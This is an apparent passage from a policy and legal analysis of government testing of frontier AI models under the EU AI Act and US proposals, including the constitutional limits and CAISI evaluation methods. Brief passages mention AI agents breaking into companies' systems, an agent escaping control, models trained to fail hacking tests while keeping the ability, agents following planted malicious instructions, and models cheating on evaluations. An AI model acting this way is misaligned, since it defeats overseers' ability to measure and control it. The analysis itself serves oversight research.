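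Officials can go further with AI systems than Article 92 allows. They may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company submit to an inspection. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but doesn't set a rate.

Inspections have an outside check that model evaluations lack. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it, and the judge verifies that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why officials suspect an infringement but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful. The amendments also let officials use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act.

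### Use since August 2026

The Commission began with written requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. The August date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler had direct contact with the process. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple request", but Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that didn't answer because of the title could be fined.

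After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in summer 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents in late November (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

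The Commission does not seem to have announced any decision compelling access under Article 92 by early December. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) shows that EU officials had access to a model by September, but companies can also give access by agreement. The delay suggests that the EU's position was weak before it could compel access.

Staffing may limit the power to compel access more than the law does. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK institute, which cannot compel anyone, has a far larger technical staff. Access also leaves some of a provider's choices hidden. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that a provider decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when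 to stop testing, and does not have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

### Searches under the US Constitution

No American agency has a general power like Article 92. If Congress created such a power, companies would challenge it under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although the Supreme Court allows an exception for "closely regulated" industries.

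In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for similar searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, making owners aware that they are subject to inspection and limiting the time, place and scope of each one.

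A testing statute could meet the third condition by listing the risks that officials may test for, the materials they may demand and the length of a test. It is less clear whether AI counts as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court noted that it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused by five votes to four to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could more easily show such a risk from a model that can break into hardened networks, but its argument from history would be weaker, because most of the recognised industries had long records of close regulation and frontier AI has almost none.

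*Patel* also describes a safer design. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. An administrative subpoena would have been enough, even without a warrant. This is a written demand that an agency can issue without a judge and that the recipient can challenge before complying. The Court added that officers who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

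Congress could copy this arrangement for models. The agency would issue a written demand, and the developer would have a few days to object before a judge while preserving the exact version of the model and its records. In an emergency, courts already allow officials to act first. Outside emergencies, American developers could have their objections heard before they had to comply. The EU procedure does not guarantee this, because a challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision.

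### Trade secrets

Model weights can cost billions of dollars to produce and lose much of their value once a competitor has them. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main authority on what the government owes a company whose secrets it demands. In that case, pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their safety data to register a product, and the agency could disclose some of the data or use it to assess competitors' applications.

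The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material marked as secret, and violating that guarantee could be a taking. From October 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use the data, so a company that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell its product.

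For AI, this means that a private test of a model is probably not a taking, but passing the weights to a competitor might be. It also gives legislatures a perverse incentive to promise less confidentiality, because the government may then owe less for a leak. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited *Monsanto*. The government had cited *Monsanto* to defend a scheme that took part of raisin growers' crops, but the Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can make people give up their rights, and distinguished pesticides because they are dangerous. A central issue in any such case over a frontier model would be whether the model is more like a dangerous product such as a pesticide or an ordinary one such as raisins.

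The constitutional remedy is also of limited use to a developer. In *Monsanto*, the company could claim compensation after the disclosure but could not get an injunction to stop it. Compensation may not repair the harm if model weights leak, and it does not protect the public if a criminal group obtains them. Rules on where testers store the weights and who can copy them therefore matter more than the right to sue.

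### The disputed free-speech argument

Developers could also argue under the First Amendment that making them hand over code and explanations is compelled speech, or that barring a release until officials have tested the model is a prior restraint on speech.

Some case law supports a free-speech objection to compulsory access. Two federal appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that computer code can be protected speech. But the court in *Corley* also held that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Programmers can read source code for its ideas, but no one reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and a test of whether a model can break into a network concerns what the weights do. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal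 judge in Florida declined to hold that a model's outputs were speech.

Requiring companies to provide written explanations raises a separate problem. Governments may require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products under a lenient standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that a California law probably went too far by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A demand for the results of a hacking test is closer to the factual disclosures covered by *Zauderer* than a demand that a company explain its chatbot's approach to political extremism, which is closer to the reports in *X Corp*. A statute that limited testers to measurable dangers would avoid most of this problem.

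### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories and is used to handling secrets. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, supply the materials the programme needs, which could include code, training data, weights and details of the architecture. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system.

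This power covers only systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials can demand only materials necessary for the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment applies only if the developer has not taken part or has not supplied what officials asked for. The bill sets no safety standard that a model must pass, so a developer that had cooperated fully could still release a model with alarming results.

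The Energy Secretary would decide what is "necessary", how often to make requests and how long testing takes. A slow or open-ended request could therefore delay a launch without any finding of danger. The programme would assess risks ranging from loss of control and weaponisation to effects on civil liberties and the labour market, and it is hard to design a test with a clear end point for the last two.

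The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, so a court could not go below that amount for an honest disagreement about scope. The EU Act instead sets a maximum fine. A more recent Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also proposes a maximum, of $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Under *Patel*, the weak point of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is that it sets no procedure for contesting a request before the fines begin. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court had already objected to penalties so heavy that they deter companies from going to court. A short clause pausing the fines during a good-faith challenge would fix much of this.

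### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

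The waiting period is the easiest part to limit because it ends automatically after a set time. But someone still has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last, and a developer could dispute that decision as strongly as any test result. A statute could tie the decision to published benchmarks, although companies would then have a reason to do badly on them.

Resident evaluators fit less easily with *Burger*, because permanent inspection has no obvious time limit. American law accepts permanent inspectors in some industries, such as meatpacking, but their job is narrow and well defined. In an AI laboratory, an evaluator with an employee's access could read about unreleased products, business plans and staff disputes. The statute would need to list the systems and records the evaluator may open, and bar other agencies from using anything else the evaluator sees.

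The power to block training gives officials the most discretion. Articles 92 and 93 of the EU Act concern testing a model and keeping it off the market, whereas a training ban would rest on a prediction about a model that does not yet exist. Officials could test earlier versions and examine the company's plans, but they could not test the model itself. The case for accepting that uncertainty is that some dangers, such as theft of the weights or an agent escaping control, can arise before release. If the law allowed such bans, it would have to define a "risky" training run, name the official who decides, and give the developer a quick hearing, because a company can lose its place at the frontier during a ban of a few months, even if a judge later overturns it.

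## Which models, which risks and how long

A government's power to test AI models needs limits on which models it covers, what officials may look for and when a test must end. Without these limits, a request to examine one model for one danger can become open-ended supervision of a company. Developers also need to know the limits early, because they plan training runs and launches months ahead.

### Compute thresholds

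The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. American lawmakers have mostly preferred a threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses it, as did Biden's 2023 executive order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports the same threshold in the Great American AI Act draft and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

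A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, because compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here is the sum for three hypothetical models:

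| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU)? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (US proposals)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the developer of the smallest model then uses 5% more compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This adds 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and brings the total to 9.45 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below both thresholds. But the model may now be able to exploit software flaws that it could previously only explain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that extra training in making good use of longer reasoning can raise performance significantly with very little compute.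 The EU Act counts such training towards the total, but the amount is usually too small to affect whether a model crosses the threshold.

A developer can also let a model use more computation on each answer, which is not included in any training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in a single pass. A model that reasons for longer or tries many answers might reach the same capability with 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the EU threshold. Other ways to stay below a threshold include fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of other models.

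One possible remedy is a separate limit on later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would prohibit post-training that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The reinforcement learning in the example would use more than four times that amount. The same amount of training to make a chatbot more polite would also be prohibited, because the limit applies to computation regardless of what the training achieves.

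De Mooy and Ansari both conclude that compute is useful only as a first screen. With it, officials can identify early which companies to talk to, and most developers can see that the rules don't apply to them. De Mooy would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and a way to detect significant changes after the main training run.

### A classified capability threshold

Executive Order 14409 instead covers models based on what they can do in cyber operations. A capability test would probably detect the effect of the reinforcement learning in the example, regardless of total compute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore calls a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities a sturdier basis than Biden's order.

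This puts developers at a disadvantage, because they cannot calculate a model's capability in advance and, in this case, cannot read the threshold either. A company may ask officials whether a model under development qualifies, but by the time the model can be tested, the company has already spent much of the money to develop it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that a classified record and an undefined standard give a developer little basis for challenging a decision it disagrees with.

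The unpublished framework seems to use a different definition from the order's. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art" or "national security risk". National security is much broader than hacking. The state of the art also changes, so a model could drop out of the category because a competitor released a better one, without becoming any less dangerous.

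The framework excludes open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials can still test those models once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But if they find something alarming, they cannot recall the published weights. Some companies that work with open weights also worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

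De Mooy proposes public thresholds with classified tests, and export control offers a precedent. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths and chip performance figures that bring a product under its rules, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could name the kinds of automated cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the test networks and scoring classified. Londoño (2026) takes a similar position in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model.

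The analogy with encryption is imperfect because competent engineers may disagree about whether a model can carry out an attack "automatically", whereas anyone can count the bits in an encryption key. A published category would therefore warn developers that a model might be covered, but they couldn't always be certain. It would work better alongside a compute figure, which a company can check for itself.

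### CAISSI's mixed purposes

Limiting which models are covered achieves little if officials can test those models for anything they like. The June order concerns cyber capabilities, yet Quartz (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in biology were among the reasons for federal scrutiny. Testing biology capabilities is sensible and has long been part of CAISI's work, but a developer that had read the order would have prepared for a cyber review.

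CAISSI's mission, as published by NIST, is broader still. Besides testing for risks, the centre assesses "the state of international SI [super intelligence] competition" and the adoption of foreign systems. It also acts as industry's main contact in government and works with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

A report that a Chinese model is insecure helps CAISI's competitive mission, so readers abroad may discount it even if the testing was sound. A report that an American model is dangerous is more believable because it goes against that mission, but CAISI has less reason to publish one. CAISI could reduce the problem by running the same tests on American and foreign models and publishing the method with each comparison.

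There is a good argument for keeping the two jobs together. They need the same specialists and equipment, and each helps officials interpret the other's results. Delaying the release of an American model protects very little if anyone can download a Chinese model that already finds software flaws as well, and officials can only know whether that is the case by testing both.

Mixed purposes also make it unclear what a company agrees to when it hands over a model. Records from a test of a model's hacking ability could help officials draft standards, compare bids for a government contract or prepare an export restriction. H.R. 9363 would forbid only regulatory use of a company's information, so officials could still use the records for standards and contracts. But a complete ban on reuse would be a mistake, because CISA and the software's maker need to know immediately if testers find that a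 model can exploit a flaw in hospital software. An agreement could allow such urgent warnings, list the other permitted uses, and require new consent for anything else.

Two further purposes might affect American testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in July that talks about a possible government stake in the company were continuing, according to Quartz. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain from approving the company's models faster than its competitors' models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Limiting the written purpose of testing to named dangers would not prevent such a demand, but it would give the company a clear reason to refuse.

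### The 30-day period

The White House text of the June order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the date when the developer plans to give it to trusted partners. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before the public release, which is later. The text sets no maximum time between the trusted partners' access and the public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, government access could start on 30 January, and the public release could come in June without exceeding the 30-day limit.

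The start of the period is also uncertain because it depends on the developer's plans. The order does not specify what happens if the developer postpones the release, or whether retraining a model to fix a flaw starts a new 30-day period. According to Axios, officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are close to launch. Reviewing a model at that stage makes a second review less likely, but it also makes each day of waiting more expensive because the product is ready to sell.

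Axios also reports that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a review would interrupt the company's internal work as well as its sales, and could stop engineers from fixing the problems that testers found. But the restriction has a serious purpose, because companies use models internally before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in a break-in during the summer of 2026.

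The order does not specify what happens when the 30 days run out. Since participation is voluntary, the developer can legally launch unless another law prevents it. But a company that has had no answer from the government may be afraid to launch, particularly after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review of this kind in June 2026, before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when it launched on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

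Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it resembled Anthropic's most powerful model, and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

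OpenAI had planned a general launch, but at first gave the model to only about 20 companies. Axios reports that the government approved the companies' participation, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July the administration approved a broad release, and the public launch began the next day.

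If the review began with the first previews, the government had about a month before trusted partners got the model, which is close to the 30 days the order allows. That is a generous count, because officials may at first have seen only plans and demonstrations. The public launch came 13 days after partners got access, and OpenAI objected to this part of the delay. It would not have broken the 30-day rule even if the framework had been in force, because the order does not limit the time between partner access and public launch.

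The trigger was just as unclear. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach its "Critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Officials compared it with Mythos and reached a more cautious view. Both judgements may have been reasonable, but without a public threshold, outsiders could not tell which one should count. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

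The review may still have been useful. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Whether that was worth two weeks depends on how serious the concerns were. OpenAI said it did not want the process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

### Default to release and a closed list of outcomes

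De Mooy's answer to the open-ended clock is a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default. If officials want to continue a restriction, they have to name the law that allows it and explain why. Every review would end in one of five ways:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

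Each outcome would come with written reasons based on published standards. OpenAI's two weeks would probably have counted as limited deployment. Officials would have had to write down what worried them about GPT-5.6, so OpenAI would have known what it had to fix.

American law already uses similar defaults for risky products and large transactions. A drug company may start a clinical trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days too. The competition authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to block the merger.

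Under the merger rules, a request for more information can extend the deadline by months, and De Mooy's "bounded delay" could also drag on if officials were free to repeat it. Allowing only one extension would prevent this. A developer could also answer questions slowly until the time runs out, so the clock should stop while officials wait for material that the developer owes them.

A default to release also assumes that the government has enough testers to finish in time. If it doesn't, a dangerous model could reach the public. Under De Mooy's rule, officials could still use an existing legal power to stop it, but only if they had already found the danger. A short review period is therefore safe only if the testing centre has enough money to do the work.

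### Trusted partners

Trusted partners can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get it. They also get a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait. By August about 100 organisations had access through the government's informal process, according to De Mooy, and there were no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for lacking such criteria, and proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a partner does. These might include whether an organisation runs critical infrastructure and can keep the model secure.

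Without criteria, it is hard to show that a choice was improper. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access before an election and refuses the other. A more ordinary risk is that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may be at a disadvantage when the government helps to select partners, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Early access could then become a reward for cooperation. Smaller companies have had little chance to influence the rules, because the White House mostly left them and open-source developers out when it previewed the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

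It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. This matters to UK AISI, which receives leading models before release. If UK AISI counts as a partner, a developer that follows the order might have to keep a model from it until the American review is over. If foreign governments cannot be partners, the framework could disrupt an arrangement that already works. Publishing the criteria for partners would settle the question without revealing how the NSA tests models.

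### The case for discretion

Officials have good reasons to want some freedom. A developer that knows the EU's compute threshold can plan to stay below it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is just under the threshold, and 17 trillion tokens would cross it. A company that knew the exact tasks in a hacking test could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact.

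Threats also change faster than written rules. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into the Zero Energy network but its successor could, so a threshold based on June's best models would have been out of date within six months. De Mooy acknowledges that thresholds for single models can miss dangers that arise when several AI agents share tools and information. When OpenAI released Sol in stages, it said that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

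These arguments support secret test questions and thresholds that officials can change quickly, but they do much less to justify an undefined review period or unpublished criteria for partners. A developer cannot train a model to get around a deadline, and a company that improves its security to qualify as a partner has done what the criteria were meant to achieve. Officials could update a public threshold by notice and apply the new one to models whose training starts later. If a danger arose that nobody foresaw, they could still ask to test a model below the threshold, as long as they gave the developer written reasons and kept to the same time limit.

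## What evidence a finding needs

A test score depends on choices the testers made, such as how long they let the model work and whether they turned off its safeguards. An official who wants to hold back a release because of a score needs a record of those choices, and so does a developer who wants to challenge it. The record should identify the exact model version, the access conditions, the prompts and tools, the token budget and the number of runs. It should also state how uncertain the result is, what went wrong during the test, and which conclusions the test cannot support.

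### A full test record

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is one of the fullest public records. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It ran the model on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To check for mistakes in its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks.

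The version matters because developers keep training a model under the same name. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack built by UK AISI, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had passed.

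Access conditions can differ between models in the same report. CAISI disabled the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, for its capability tests but left them on for its safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 had no outer safeguards in the safeguard tests because someone who downloads the weights would run it that way. A buyer can use the safeguard results to compare the American products with the Chinese download, but not to judge which developer better trained its model to refuse, because the American models had extra protection.

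The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by several points. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Token budgets matter most in long tasks, where a model may fail because it ran out of tokens. A finding that a model "cannot" do a task therefore applies only to the budget it was given. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens for each of its harder hacking and programming tasks. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 20 million total input tokens would use 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. For The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute let some models use up to 100 million tokens.

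The record also has to define its margins of error. The GLM-5.2 report gives standard errors, whereas CAISI's report on another Chinese model two months earlier gave 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide, for its combined scores. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 on one programming test, which would be roughly 41.7 ± 9 as a 95% interval.

Reports need version control too. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Either one date is wrong or CAISI revised the text without marking the change. The discrepancy is harmless here, but it would matter if an agency had restricted a model between those dates and a court needed to know what the report contained on the day of the restriction.

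### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first big comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.
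- One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, averaged over 13 benchmarks.
- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

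The jailbreak result is the easiest to use because it gives both rates. The summary gives only a ratio for the hijacked agents, and "12 times more likely" could mean 12% versus 1% or 60% versus 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know the actual rates.

The result on state narratives has the same problem. CAISI asked the models "politically sensitive questions", as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes them, and counted how often the answers matched misleading party claims. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the rate for V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The gap was only about two to three percentage points in English but much larger in Chinese, so a buyer whose customers write in Chinese has more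 reason to worry.

The questions also changed between reports. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI reported that the model aligned with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set and warned that these scores were not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek V3.1 report, so they do not show that Kimi was twice as bad as DeepSeek.

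A more basic objection is that the measure covers only one government's claims. It can show that a model repeats Chinese state narratives, which is a defect in a product people use for information. But CAISI did not report a matching test for American official narratives, so the measure cannot show that American models are politically neutral. Someone also has to decide which claims are misleading, and readers can judge those decisions only if they can see the questions and the marking rules.

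In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick claimed more than the evidence supports. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results support caution about DeepSeek's models, but testing three models from one company on 19 benchmarks provides little evidence about foreign AI in general. Findings would be easier to trust if the documents announcing them left out political statements.

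### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it lagged the American frontier by about eight months. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, although CAISI noted that a limited number of third parties might have seen the tasks in one.

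CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher should solve it about three times in four.

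| Model | Combined score, 95% interval | Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Software (PortBench, not public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 71% | 78% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 32% | 44% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 32% | 41% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions (90% against 91%) and slightly beat it in mathematics, but fell well behind on programming, hacking and abstract reasoning. Training data that contained the answers to popular public tests could explain only part of this pattern, because the hacking benchmark on which V4 Pro trailed is also public.

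CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. This is an important protection because a tester who chooses benchmarks afterwards can produce almost any ranking. CAISI also disclosed several weaknesses. It estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and its software scores on one public benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets.

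The weighting of the combined score needs more scrutiny than it got. Each of the five fields counts equally, but in V4 Pro's results mathematics had three benchmarks while hacking and abstract reasoning had one each. A faulty hacking test would therefore distort the combined score more than a faulty mathematics test.

The eight-month estimate is also less stable than it sounds. Using the same general method, CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to an American model about six months older, and in hacking to one about four months older. The AI Security Institute found that the lag of open-weight models in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it recorded in 2025. An official who argues that delaying an American release will protect people should cite the lag for the specific danger and give it as a range.

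CAISI's reports don't always favour American companies. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model. In its 2026 evaluation, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### When a lead is too small to count

V4 Pro scored 51 points more than GPT-5.4 mini. Whether that is a real lead depends on the margin of error for the difference, which is larger than the margin for either score. If the errors are independent, the margins combine as follows:

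√(28² + 46²) = √2900 ≈ 54

V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is therefore 51 ± 54, so the true difference could lie anywhere from −3 to 105. At the low end, GPT-5.4 mini is very slightly better, and at the high end, V4 Pro has about 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a given task. These figures don't establish which model is better. CAISI properly called the scores "similar" and used GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for its price comparison. By contrast, Opus 4.6 has a clear lead over V4 Pro of 199 ± 39.

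The errors may not be independent, however. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, and if CAISI misjudged how hard those tasks were, both scores would move together. This makes the difference between them more certain than the sum suggests. A correlation of only 0.12 would bring the margin of error just under 51, making V4 Pro's lead narrowly statistically significant. CAISI could settle this by publishing the margin of error for each difference it relies on.

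These margins don't account for the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked level with Opus 4.6, which is 199 points higher on CAISI's scale. Changing the tests can therefore matter about seven times as much as the published ± 28. Before a finding leads to a consequence such as the loss of a government contract, officials should check both whether the intervals overlap and whether the ranking holds on a different reasonable set of tests.

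### Models that cheat

A model can also score well without the skill the test was meant to measure. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it.

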